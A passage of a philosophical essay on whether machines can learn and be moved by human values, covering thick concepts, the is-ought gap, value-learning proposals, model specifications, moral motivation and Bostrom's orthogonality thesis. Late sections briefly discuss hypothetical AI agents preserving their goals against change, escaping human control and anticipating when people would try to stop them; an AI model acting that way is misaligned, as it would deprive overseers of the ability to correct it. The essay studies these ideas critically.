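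The two groups often differed more when the features themselves were hard to judge. They gave significantly different answers for up to 63% of the contentious meals, compared with 38% of meals overall. The second group also noticed fewer forbidden features, giving lower scores than the first group to 11 of the 12 features in the four codes.

The researchers tested whether the groups differed only because the first group didn't know what the questions were for. They told some people the setting, for instance that they were helping to find out whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", and the difference from the second group remained. For meals and dogs, this information made no significant difference on average to how people judged the features. It also made no significant difference whether the second group gave their verdict before or after the reasons, or whether the question was about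 breaking the rule or complying with it.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when asked whether a rule was broken. Calling a medium-sized dog large is at worst an inaccurate description, but saying that it breaks the rules could lead to someone losing their home. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly. If it is right, people decide what "breaks the rule" partly out of a concern for fairness that isn't in the rule. A rule about dogs is much simpler than the concept of cruelty, and this one came with a complete list of forbidden features. Yet someone who relied on other people's reports of those features would have predicted too many violations.

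The researchers then trained programs on each kind of answer and tested how well the programs predicted the second group's verdicts. Programs trained on the feature reports did worse and were more likely to find violations where people hadn't. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, training a small language model on verdicts instead of features improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1%, though results on the comments were noisy.

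This is a fairly good small-scale demonstration of McDowell's worry, but it is also evidence against using that worry to support the gap argument. The programs that learned from verdicts predicted people's judgements better, though they presumably had no concern for fairness or for dog owners. They needed examples of people's judgements, but they didn't need to share the concern behind them.

### What agreement would show

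If a language model applied "cruel" to new cases just as people do, this would show that some pattern connects the descriptions it reads with the word, because a computer program can only follow patterns. It would also count against the claim that only a being with human concerns can find that pattern. But it wouldn't show that McDowell was wrong about his outsider, because a language model is a very different kind of learner from that outsider.

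McDowell's outsider doesn't try to understand why people admire what they admire, but a language model learns from text in which people constantly explain this to one another. When a man in a novel reads his wife's letter aloud at dinner, she might leave the room, and her brother might ask him how he could do such a thing when she had trusted him. The model may not care about the wife, but such scenes give it plenty of evidence about what people find cruel and why.

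McDowell also anticipated that somebody might invent a plain word for what cruel acts have in common. He answered that we might learn the new word only by relying on people who had already mastered "cruel". A model learns "cruel" this way, so its ability is second-hand. But a child also depends on other people to learn the word, so this dependence doesn't show that a model can't learn it.

A test of whether cruelty has a *plain* shape would have to be stricter than most tests of moral judgement. If we ask a model whether it was cruel of a man to humiliate his wife, the word "humiliate" already implies most of the answer. We would have to describe the scene without such words, giving only what he read out, who was at the table and what his wife had said to him the day before. Even then, a model trained on ordinary text would judge the scene using what it had learned about humiliation.

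High overall agreement can hide failures in difficult cases. If a test has 90 obvious situations, such as a stabbing, and 10 hard ones, a model that gets the obvious ones right and tosses a coin for the rest will score about 95%. People also disagree about the hard cases, as they did about the meals, so agreement with the majority may not mean much there. The most useful cases would be unlike anything in the training text but clear to people once they thought about them. If a model did well on the familiar cases and badly on these, we might suspect that it had learned where people use the word but not why they use it there.

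A failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the right concerns either. A model that had read mostly American text might not see why the old man's dance is pious, and an American might miss it too. If reading more Chinese novels corrected the mistake, the model had lacked information rather than the right concerns.

### The word "right"

Thick words at least give a learner some idea of where to look. Tact has something to do with people's feelings, and courage with danger. The word "right" helps much less. Philosophers usually discuss McDowell's argument in connection with thick words, but Roberts shows that he meant it to apply to evaluation in general. An exchange on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that predates today's large language models, is about whether a machine could learn the word "right" well enough to act on it.

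Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* argues that if we told a powerful machine to "do the right thing", it might well not understand "right" as we intuitively mean it, even if it were otherwise good at understanding language. Unlike categories whose boundaries are simple to describe whatever one values, "right" has a boundary that follows human values, which contain a lot of detail. It seems simple to us only because we already have those values. This is close to McDowell's claim, except that the page says only that an outsider would need a great deal of information to find the pattern, not that there is no pattern to find.

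The page adds that examples may leave out something important. For instance, 18 things might matter to whether an act is right, but only 17 of them vary in the examples the machine has seen. Suppose a machine learns about kindness from cases in which people tell pleasant lies about things nobody can change, such as a haircut or a speech that is already over. It may conclude that pleasant lies are kind. If Ana then asks whether her cough sounds serious, the machine may tell her the cough is nothing, because in all its examples the truth would have come too late to help.

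A commenter on the page found these arguments weak. If human values contain a lot of information, the commenter wrote, the machine will need proportionally more data, but the kind of problem stays the same. Like most people, a machine could have an incomplete set of tentative views about what is right, some of them quite firm, such as that one shouldn't override other people's choices. It wouldn't have to turn "right" into a formula that scores every outcome and then look for the highest score. But the commenter agreed that many people were too optimistic about this working automatically.

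Later developments have favoured the commenter's view of how machines would learn the word "right". Language models learned to use it from enormous amounts of text, in which most of the things that matter do vary. People have written a great deal about doctors who lied to spare their patients' feelings, and a current model can explain why a comforting lie about a cough differs from one about a haircut. When someone asks such a model what would be right, it usually offers several considerations rather than calculating a score.

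The page's argument is stronger for cases that nobody has written about, where one of the 18 things might vary for the first time. It is stronger still for a machine that does search for the highest score. According to the page, such a search tends to find extreme cases, where an idea learned from ordinary examples is least reliable. A machine with a slightly wrong idea of kindness might do little harm if it only answered Ana's questions. But if it compared thousands of things it could say to her and chose the one it rated kindest, it might choose something so reassuring that she never went to a doctor.

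## From what people want to what ought to be done

Even if the machine in Ana's hallway knew everything about what she wants, it would still have to decide whether to tell her where the cigarettes are. Hume's law applies directly here, because the machine needs a conclusion about what it ought to do.

Some researchers hope that machines can learn values by observing people. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) accept that a machine can learn people's preferences this way, but argue that anyone who expects it to learn ethics from observation alone commits the naturalistic fallacy. G. E. Moore coined that term in 1903, mainly for attempts to define "good" in terms of natural properties such as pleasure. Kim and colleagues use it for inferring an "ought" from an "is", as in "Few people are honest, so dishonesty is ethical".

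### Learning from what people do

One of their examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from the people who wrote to it on Twitter. When some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in kind, and Microsoft shut it down immediately. Someone who argued that Tay's replies were acceptable because people do talk like that would be committing the fallacy. Tay itself did not commit it, because it copied people without drawing any conclusion about how it ought to talk.

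A robotic wheelchair learned in a similar way with better results. It observed pedestrians keeping to the right and did the same. Kim and colleagues point out that on a crowded New York street it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair behaved well because it learned from pedestrians who behaved well, and somebody had to judge that they were good pedestrians to copy.

The Moral Machine, a website run by the MIT Media Lab, asks visitors whom a self-driving car should save when it can't save everyone. It has collected over 30 million answers from more than 180 countries. One group of researchers used them to estimate how much people value saving, say, a young person rather than an old one. Describing people's opinions this way involves no fallacy. But suppose people in some region care less about the lives of an ethnic minority. A car that followed their opinions would act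 on their prejudice. The website's dilemmas never mention ethnicity, but leaving it out is an ethical choice and makes the description of people's opinions less accurate.

Another group combined the answers as if they were votes. In a 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues reconstruct the group's reasoning: people gave this option the most points, the option with the most points is the right one, so this option is right. The argument is valid because its second premise is normative, but that premise is hard to believe. In 1838, for example, delegates to a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the right to vote.

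In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel considers three ways to avoid writing down moral principles for a machine. It could imitate a moral expert, learn from data about many people, or evolve in a simulated society where engineers keep the most moral versions of the machine. But someone must still decide who the expert is, whether the data should include sociopaths, and which versions are the most moral. Gabriel concludes that inference from human data can't solve the alignment problem by itself.

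### Principles that facts can test

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose that ethical theory supplies the principles, and that each principle implies a "test proposition" that must be true for a plan to be ethical. Observation then shows whether the proposition is true.

One of their principles, generalisation, is that if my reasons justify an action, they justify it for anyone else who has the same reasons. So I must be able to believe that my plan would still make sense if everyone with those reasons acted on them.

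Suppose an engineer programs a self-driving ambulance to use its siren whenever this would get it to its destination sooner. Let C(a) mean that engineer a's ambulance would get there sooner with the siren, and let A(a) mean that it uses the siren. The plan passes only if

◇ₐ P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that", P means "it is physically possible that", ∀x means "for everyone x", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ₓ means that x treats the first thing as a sufficient reason for the second. In words, the engineer must be able to believe that the siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip, including the drive back to the garage.

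We can investigate this by asking drivers. If most of them say they would stop making way once they heard sirens all day, we have evidence that the siren would no longer save time. The condition is then false, and the plan is unethical. A plan to use the siren only in emergencies would probably pass, since drivers already make way for ambulances that do this.

The survey doesn't ask drivers whether misusing a siren is wrong. Even when Kim and colleagues use people's moral opinions, they treat them as evidence about what will happen. In some countries, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, and other drivers expect it and make room. Elsewhere, people consider this wrong and nobody expects it, so it could cause a crash. A principle of producing the most benefit therefore requires different actions in the two places.

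The generalisation test has trouble with some harmless plans. Suppose Ana shops on Tuesday mornings because the supermarket is empty then. If everyone with that reason did the same, the supermarket would be full, so her plan seems to fail the test. Kim and colleagues could reply that a plan should state its reasons as generally as possible. Ana's real plan is then to shop whenever it is quiet, and if everyone did that, shoppers would spread out over the week. This seems right, but somebody has to decide which description gives her real reasons, and a thief could try to pass the test by adding irrelevant details to the description of his plan.

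The principles also need a defence. Kim and colleagues briefly explain why they find their principles reasonable but leave the full defence to other philosophers. Their method therefore shows how a machine could combine an "ought" with facts, but it depends on people having already found the right "ought".

### "Machines ought to do what people want"

A much simpler way to satisfy Hume's law is to add the bridge premise that machines ought to do what people want. This premise and the facts about what people want together entail what machines ought to do.

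Kim and colleagues discuss a closely related premise, that machines ought to have our values. They accept that it makes the argument valid but raise two objections. The first is that most people cheat a little, and machines that imitated them would cause harm. The second is that the premise defeats itself, because people don't want to have the values they observe in other people. In the 2021 article, they add that such a premise only moves the problem to a deeper level, where we can ask what facts justify the conclusion that machines ought to imitate us.

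The objection about cheating works against a machine that copies what people do, but it is weaker against one that does what they want, since a man who cheats on his expenses doesn't usually want his bank's computer to cheat him. If people don't want machines to copy the values they see around them, a machine that does what people want won't copy those values. The objection about facts also counts against the normative premises that Kim and colleagues favour, because if Hume's law is true, facts alone don't justify any substantive normative premise.

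A better reason to doubt the premise is that people sometimes want bad things. Gabriel describes three kinds of case. People want things that harm them because of ignorance, addiction or too little concern for the future. They want to control other people's private lives or see others suffer. And people who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, so a machine that gave them only what they wanted would leave them badly off.

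We could restrict the premise to what people would want if they were rational and well informed. This helps with a smoker who believes that cigarettes are harmless, but not with a malicious person who understands his situation perfectly. As Gabriel notes, Hume thought that a person could be fully informed and good at choosing means while having any end at all. Some philosophers answer that rationality also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends are worthless.

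The restricted premise is also harder to apply. A machine can't observe what Ana would want if she were better informed, so it has to correct the preferences it does observe. Some corrections are easy to justify, such as replacing a false belief about lung disease. Others, such as ignoring whatever she says during a craving, depend on a view about which of her states of mind should count.

*Endorsed* preferences are the ones a person would keep after thinking hard about what she values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, treats informed and reflective preferences as only a partial solution. They work when people change their minds because they have learned or understood something, but people's values also change in other ways. Suppose Ana starts smoking again and after a year is content to be a smoker. She knows the same things as before, so neither the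 earlier Ana nor the later one is better informed. The premise that a machine should serve endorsed preferences then doesn't settle which of them it should serve.

Gabriel also considers having machines serve people's interests instead of their wants. A machine that promoted Ana's well-being wouldn't help her harm herself. But stealing might be in her interest, and that wouldn't entitle her to steal or the machine to help her.

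### The duties of an assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine should follow the norms of its social role. They point out that companies already train language models roughly this way but describe it as learning human preferences. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether they are helpful, truthful or harmless, and someone can judge a recipe helpful without wanting to cook it.

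For a general-purpose machine like Ana's, the relevant norms are those of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant allows for the possibility that it is wrong about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best. It gives weight to the values behind a request, which can matter more than the request itself. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade someone who wants to hurt another person in anger, and refuse if asked to do the harm itself.

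This bridge premise is more modest than "machines ought to do what people want", and it handles malice better. It also resembles Searle's argument about promising. If calling something Ana's assistant already implies that it has duties to her, then we accept those duties when we call it that. A critic can add that not every role is a good one, since a getaway driver ought not to do his job even if he excels at it.

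Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate and agree on its standards. Gabriel similarly looks for fair ways to choose principles, because he doubts that anyone could persuade the whole world of a single moral theory, even a true one, and thinks that building one into powerful machines would impose it on everybody else. One option is to start from human rights, which people in different traditions support for different reasons. Another, borrowed from the political philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or their place in society.

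These procedures also rest on an "ought", the conviction that people are free and equal. Someone who believed that nobles should rule would see no reason to use them. That doesn't make the conviction arbitrary, but a survey couldn't establish it.

### What kind of fact is an "ought"?

Metaethics covers whether a normative premise can be true and how anyone could know it. The main metaethical views have different implications for a machine designed to learn what is right.

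Naturalists think that moral facts are natural facts, perhaps in the way that water is H₂O. In the 1980s the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is roughly what she would want herself to want if she fully understood her situation. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, but who is dehydrated and would be helped more by clear liquids. If Railton is right, a machine that knew enough about Lonnie could find out what is good for him. Hume's law doesn't rule this out, because chemists discovered that water is H₂O by investigation, without deducing it from what people already said about water. Moore would object that we can still sensibly ask whether what Lonnie would want if he were fully informed is really good, but people could once sensibly ask whether water was really H₂O, even though it is.

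Non-naturalists think moral facts are a kind of their own. W. D. Ross, for example, thought careful reflection reveals them, much as it reveals that a contradiction can't be true. Susan and Michael Anderson followed Ross when they built GenEth, a program that works out general principles from ethicists' judgements about particular cases. On Ross's view, such a program could learn about right and wrong from ethicists as it might learn about stars from astronomers. Kim and colleagues object that we can't tell whether ethicists are reliable until we have identified the right principles without them. They also cite evidence that irrelevant details affect people's moral intuitions and that ethicists' intuitions are much like everyone else's. These objections are serious, but they apply as much to a student of ethics as to GenEth.

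Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism, the view McDowell was arguing against. If it is true, a machine can judge that something is wrong without access to any special moral facts, but it must have something like an attitude of disapproval. A program that only predicted what people would condemn would be reporting moral judgments without making any of its own. Expressivism gives the gap argument the most support. But whether a machine can have attitudes depends on how its internal states work, and Hume's law doesn't settle that.

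Constructivists think that what we ought to do depends on the result of some procedure, such as finding principles that everyone could reasonably accept. A machine might be able to carry out such a procedure, and the generalisation test is partly an attempt to describe one precisely enough for a machine to use. It is harder to explain why that procedure should have authority over anyone.

Error theorists such as J. L. Mackie think that people who make moral claims are trying to state objective moral facts, and that the claims are false because no such facts exist. If this is right, neither a machine nor Ana's sister can know that they morally ought to refuse Ana a cigarette, but both could still know that she wants one.

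Gabriel thinks this debate matters less to engineers than it seems. In practice, a machine can only follow somebody's beliefs about value. Doing so could be sensible even if there are no objective values, because shared moral beliefs help people cooperate and would keep a machine from serving many malicious goals. An error theorist could agree, provided "sensible" means only that it would help people get what they want.

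### Bringing up a child

A child also learns by watching people who often behave badly, and her parents may be wrong about what they teach her. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that parents successfully reward children for behaviour the parents already consider right, but write that teaching a machine in this style "does not add up to genuine ethical reasoning". If learning this way were a reason to think a machine could never judge what is right, it would be hard to see how children learn to do so.

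In a 2017 article on moral learning, Railton argued that children can learn morality without an innate moral faculty. Even infants seem to form expectations about which people and actions help or harm others as well as themselves. Children also learn to imagine how an action would feel to someone else. Railton thought a child could use these general abilities to reach judgements that differ from her community's.

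The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others found that young children treat some rules as depending on authority and others as independent of it. A child may say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would still be wrong. Although she learned both rules from adults, she doesn't treat adults as the final authority on whether hitting is wrong.

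A child can also use what her parents taught her to criticize them. Suppose a father tells his daughter to be polite to everyone and is then rude to a waiter. If she had learned only to copy him, she would be rude too, but if she has learned the rule, she can see that he broke it. She is applying his own "ought" to a case he overlooked, and a machine that had learned the same rule could do so too.

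Kim and colleagues can answer that they are asking what justifies a moral judgement, not how somebody learns to make one. The distinction is fair, since a father's approval doesn't make politeness right, and neither does a company's. But when his daughter defends her judgement, she gives reasons that depend on her other beliefs about how to treat people. If such reasons are enough to justify her judgement, we need a further argument to show that they aren't enough to justify a machine's.

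Such an argument could start from empathy, which plays a large part in Railton's account of moral learning. A machine without feelings may therefore lack one of the ways a child discovers that her teachers are wrong. It would have to rely on what people tell it about their suffering.

### Feedback that is never final

In *Learning Normativity*, the AI researcher Abram Demski asks how a machine could learn norms when none of its teachers is fully reliable. He compares this to learning a language. Children hear plenty of mistakes, no grammar book covers every case, and adults can usually, but not always, recognise a bad sentence. Yet nearly everyone learns to speak well, and some people learn to speak better than their teachers.

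Demski therefore wants a machine to treat every rule, example and correction as evidence that it may later reinterpret. Suppose Ana's machine starts with a probability of 0.5 that it should mention her resolution when she asks for a cigarette. One morning she tells it that it was right to mention the resolution. If the machine assumes she is four times as likely to say this if it should remind her as if it shouldn't, the probability rises to 0.8. On the next three evenings she tells it to stop. If it gives each of these remarks equal weight in the other direction, the odds go from 4 to 1 in favour to 16 to 1 against, a probability of about 0.06.

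Suppose the machine learns that Ana says such things during every craving and takes them back at breakfast. It may conclude that her evening remarks are no evidence of whether the reminders are right. If it has recorded what she said and when, it can drop those three remarks from the calculation and return to 0.8. Demski gives a similar example, in which a machine learns that his feedback is worse just before lunch.

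But the machine could have drawn the opposite lesson, that Ana is honest in the evening and says at breakfast what she thinks she should say. To choose between these interpretations, it needs a standard for judging feedback. It could learn that standard from people too, but then it would need another standard for judging what they tell it about feedback, and so on. Demski hopes to avoid an endless series of separate lessons by having one system learn at all these levels together, so that what it learns at one level helps it at the others.

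Demski (2020), in *Normativity*, distinguishes descriptive questions from normative ones. The arguments that people accept are facts about their brains, and an inquiry into them can end. He thinks that no such final fact settles what people should value, and that we can only keep revising our views, including our views about which revisions are legitimate. A reader, Bunthut, objected that a system able to revise anything would have no rational limits on what it could come to believe. Demski answered that he wanted something like a computer, whose hardware stays fixed while it runs almost any program.

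Jérémy, who reviewed the proposal with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, found it thought-provoking but pointed out that it leaves the regress unsolved. He saw no guarantee that different systems examining themselves would reach the same conclusions. He also questioned the comparison with language, because there is no single correct way to use a language. For instance, journalists and novelists follow different norms about facts.

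The same doubts apply to people, who also revise their moral views without a final standard and don't all end up agreeing. Demski's proposal suggests how a learner could start with other people's views of what ought to be done and later reject some of them. It doesn't show how to get an "ought" from facts alone, since every correction Ana gives already reflects her view of what the machine should do.

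### Premises in writing

Developers can also tell a machine what it ought to do. Several now publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these contain bridge premises. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, ranks the company's own rules above instructions from businesses that use the model, and those above instructions from users. It also instructs the model to mention briefly when a user's request seems to conflict with her long-term goals, and then to respect her decision.

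In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models. It says that when someone wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

In such sentences, the companies state what the model should do, and they often explain why. Neither claims to have deduced the sentences from data about its users. If we add the facts that Ana is an adult, that cigarettes are legal and that the danger is mainly to her, Anthropic's sentence supports the conclusion that Claude should tell her where the packet is. It doesn't entail this, because "generally" allows exceptions.

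Publishing a premise doesn't make it true. A company may choose one because it is good for business, and training may not produce a model that follows it. But these documents answer the narrow complaint that a machine has no "ought" to start from, and they make it easier for people outside the company to find that "ought" and dispute it.

### What to tell Ana

On Sunday, Ana asked the machine to refuse if she asked for cigarettes on Thursday. It is now Thursday, and she asks where the packet is. She knows what smoking does to her, and she will probably regret it on Friday. The table gives some bridge premises and what each implies, given these facts.

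| The machine ought to ... | On Thursday, it should ... |
|---|---|
| do what Ana asks at the moment | tell her |
| do what she asked for when she was calm | refuse |
| protect her health | refuse, even if she had never asked it to |
| do what a good assistant would do | remind her of Sunday, ask whether she has changed her mind, and then perhaps tell her |
| sell as many cigarettes as possible | tell her, and offer to order more |

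More information can change what a premise implies. For example, if Ana had said on Sunday that she was joking, the second premise would no longer support a refusal. But we can't use further facts about Ana to decide between the premises unless we add another "ought" that makes those facts relevant.

Even a carefully stated principle can leave Ana's case open. Kim and colleagues hold that we shouldn't interfere with another person's ethical plans without her informed consent. In their example, a passer-by forcibly pulls back a woman who has stepped into the street to catch a bus without noticing a car. This doesn't violate her autonomy, because she had planned to cross only if no cars were coming. Ana, however, knows the relevant facts. She consented to the refusal on Sunday and is withdrawing her consent on Thursday, and the principle doesn't settle which of the two plans counts as hers.

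If Ana's sister had hidden the packet, she would face the same choice. The machine's manufacturer could at least decide in advance and publish its decision. Ana could then have read on Sunday that the machine would give in after one reminder, and left the cigarettes with her sister instead.

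## Knowing what is wanted without being moved by it

A confidence trickster has to know what his victims want, such as whether a widower hopes for company or a quick profit. He makes his living from that knowledge, but it doesn't move him to give them what they want. A machine could know human goals in the same way, so even if it knew exactly what a person wanted, it might not try to help.

Hardly anyone thinks that knowing what somebody wants is enough to make us help. Philosophers do disagree about whether judging that we *ought* to help necessarily gives us some motive to do it. If it does, a machine that correctly judged what it ought to do for someone would also have some motive to do it.

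### The amoralist

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), motivational internalists hold that nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement without some motive to act on it. The motive may be weak, and a stronger desire, depression or weakness of will can defeat it. Externalists think that a moral judgement moves people only if they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to be moral, and that most people happen to have one.

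Michael Smith argued for internalism on the grounds that people's motives change when they change their minds about what is right. In the encyclopedia's example, Jones has been protesting outside an abortion clinic when Thomson persuades her that abortion is permissible, and we expect her to stop. Smith thought externalists could explain this only by saying that Jones has a standing desire to do whatever is right. He objected that a good person cares directly about her friends and about justice, and that someone who cared only about doing right would be making a fetish of it.

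Externalists reply that one person can have both kinds of motive. The philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir adds that a wish to help someone may start from a desire to be moral and later continue without that desire. This answer seems good enough, and with it both sides can explain why Jones goes home.

The usual test case is the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but doesn't care about them at all. Externalists say we can easily imagine such a person, so he must be possible. Internalists answer that he isn't really making moral judgements. R. M. Hare thought people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, as an unrepentant criminal hoping for a shorter sentence might when he tells the judge he knows what he did was "wrong".

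A harder case for internalists is a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years because she thinks she ought to. She decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, but still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and she is sincere. Some internalists therefore require only that related judgements motivate her, such as her own earlier ones. Others look to her community and count a belief as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people there. On this second view, a machine with no moral motives might still make moral judgements, if it could belong to a community of people who had such motives.

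If the stricter internalists are right, a machine that feels no pull towards doing what it calls right isn't judging anything to be right. That would support the gap argument if "grasping" means judging. But the criminal's trick works only if he knows what the judge considers wrong. So internalists can deny that he makes a moral judgement and still accept that he knows what other people value and want.

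### Evidence from patients and offenders

The philosopher Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that people with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain, refute internalism. Such injuries can leave people able to reason normally about moral questions and reach the usual answers. But they often fail to act accordingly, and emotionally charged material doesn't produce the usual change in how well their skin conducts electricity. Roskies took this as a sign that their moral judgements don't motivate them.

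Roskies's critics replied that these patients may have lost their moral concepts, may use moral words only in Hare's inverted commas, or may be motivated after all. Patients injured as adults don't usually become violent, which could mean that their moral judgements still restrain them a little or only that they have good habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Roskies called the evidence inconclusive because nobody had yet done the best-designed tests.

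There is much more research on psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation and reduced guilt and empathy. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and depressives as the externalist's everyday examples of amoralists. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy et al., 2013) gave 102 students dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. Stronger psychopathic traits predicted what students said they would do, but not what they judged to be right. This is roughly what an externalist would expect. However, the choices were hypothetical, and even the highest scorers may have had some moral motivation, which an amoralist lacks.

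Other studies suggest that the judgements themselves are different. James Blair tested people in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that they struggled to tell moral offences from breaches of convention, a distinction the children in Turiel's studies could make. If they don't understand the difference, they aren't examples of people who judge correctly but don't care.

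Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later found that psychopathy as a whole didn't predict worse performance on this sort of task, though the part of the psychopathy checklist that covers emotional deficits did. They had told participants that exactly half of the items belonged in each category, which *Psychopaths and blame* argues made the task easier. The paper also argues that intelligence, which explained 54% of the variation in answers, can help people pick up patterns in how others use moral words. A language model could also pass by learning how people use moral words, so passing wouldn't show that it had any moral motivation.

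Psychopathy's effect on moral judgement may also depend on the kind of wrong. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to a victim's distress. The study separated causing emotional distress from causing physical harm and found that psychopathy did affect people's judgements. Hauser and colleagues (2021), in *Rational, emotional, or both*, studied 60 offenders and linked different components of psychopathy to opposite moral decisions. An overall psychopathy score can hide such differences, which may be one reason earlier studies conflict.

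In one experiment, some participants said whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others said whether society would. If people high in psychopathy differ only in their own standards, they should describe society's standards much as everyone else does. According to *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), the results suggest that they differ somewhat both in their own standards and in how they describe society's. Psychopathy is therefore not a clean example for either side of the internalism debate.

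The evidence about reading other minds is less divided. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (2016) reports that people with psychopathy don't appear to be impaired on theory-of-mind tasks, as long as the tasks don't involve emotional content. That exception gives some support to critics who say that lacking feelings can limit what a person knows. But a person can evidently know a good deal about what others think and want while caring unusually little about it.

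### Nearly any goal with nearly any intelligence

The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar claim about machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that an agent could in principle have nearly any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. He called this the orthogonality thesis because we can picture intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with almost every point on the graph representing a possible agent. For example, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible.

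By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He claimed only that such agents are possible, which doesn't imply that they are likely or that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked.

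An opponent might say that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn what is good, and that this knowledge would make it want what is good. Someone who accepts the Humean theory of motivation can reject the second step, since on that theory no belief moves anyone without a desire. But Bostrom gave three ways in which the thesis could survive without Hume:

- A machine's moral beliefs might move it a little, while a much stronger desire for paperclips moved it more.
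- A machine might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- A machine might be so alien that nothing in it worked like a belief or a desire.

The first of these would be enough to worry Ana, since a slight reluctance to harm her wouldn't protect her from a machine with a much stronger wish to sell cigarettes. The second is less convincing for a machine trained on human writing, because such a machine will come across nearly every moral belief people have recorded. It might still represent those beliefs as other people's without holding them itself.

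Bostrom also distinguished intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never minds what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at scheduling everything painful for a Tuesday.

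The forum post *The domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out much more of Bostrom's graph than he admits. That may well be right, but the objection applies to a given machine only if there are moral truths, the machine can recognise them, and recognising them moves it strongly enough to override its other goals. Greater skill at planning doesn't obviously guarantee any of these conditions.

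Another objection is that people use "intelligence" in two senses when they argue that a superintelligent machine might threaten human existence. They often combine the orthogonality thesis with the claim that such a machine could escape human control. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* argues that the claim about control assumes general intelligence, whereas the orthogonality thesis assumes only skill at finding means to a goal. If general intelligence includes the ability to reason about goals, the two claims may not be about the same machine.

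But a machine that was good enough at planning across many subjects might get out of control without needing to reflect wisely on its goals. And a machine that could reflect on its goals might not act on its conclusions, just as the trickster can argue intelligently about honesty and still keep deceiving people.

If Bostrom is right, the danger from a capable machine with a bad goal doesn't come from ignorance about people. Such a machine would plan better if it knew what people wanted, because it could then predict when they would help it and when they would try to stop it. His thesis is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim that machines can't know what people want.

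### Would a general reasoner change its goal?

Bostrom argued that an agent usually has a reason to keep its present final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A mother who wants her children to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, even if it would make her content. But he allowed that an agent might change its goals so that others would trust it, or because it has a final goal about which goals to have. Ana has such a goal, since she wants to become someone who doesn't want cigarettes.

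Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, rejects the idea that an intelligent machine would keep its original goal no matter how much it learned. The first of his two reasons is that a machine's understanding of the world affects how it interprets its goal. Suppose a machine that makes paperclips has used up all the paper and all the people who could have used the clips. It has to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as a paperclip when nobody can ever use it as one.

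Technical definitions don't entirely solve the problem, because they rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Suppose someone in the eighteenth century had ordered a machine to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists thought burning things released. If the machine had later learned modern chemistry, it would have had to abandon the order or work out what its owner would have wanted if he had known there was no phlogiston.

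This is a good argument that goals can drift as a machine learns, but it gives us little reason to expect them to improve. Totschnig himself thinks we can't predict how a very advanced machine would reinterpret its instructions.

His second, more ambitious reason is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are, including that a goal has force only if some value supports it. He concludes that such a machine would adopt only goals it considered valid, so we needn't fear that it would turn the universe into paperclips.

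Totschnig calls this argument incontrovertible, but the amoralist is a problem for it. A machine might know that people want paperclips for holding paper together, and that nobody has any reason to want a billion more, and still go on making them. To conclude that it would stop, we have to assume that it cares whether a value supports its goal. That assumption resembles internalism, with judgements about whether a goal is valid in place of moral judgements. Totschnig could reply that something that doesn't care whether its goals are valid isn't really pursuing goals at all. But Scheffler's cat pursues a goal when it waits for a mouse, even though it has no idea what would make waiting worthwhile.

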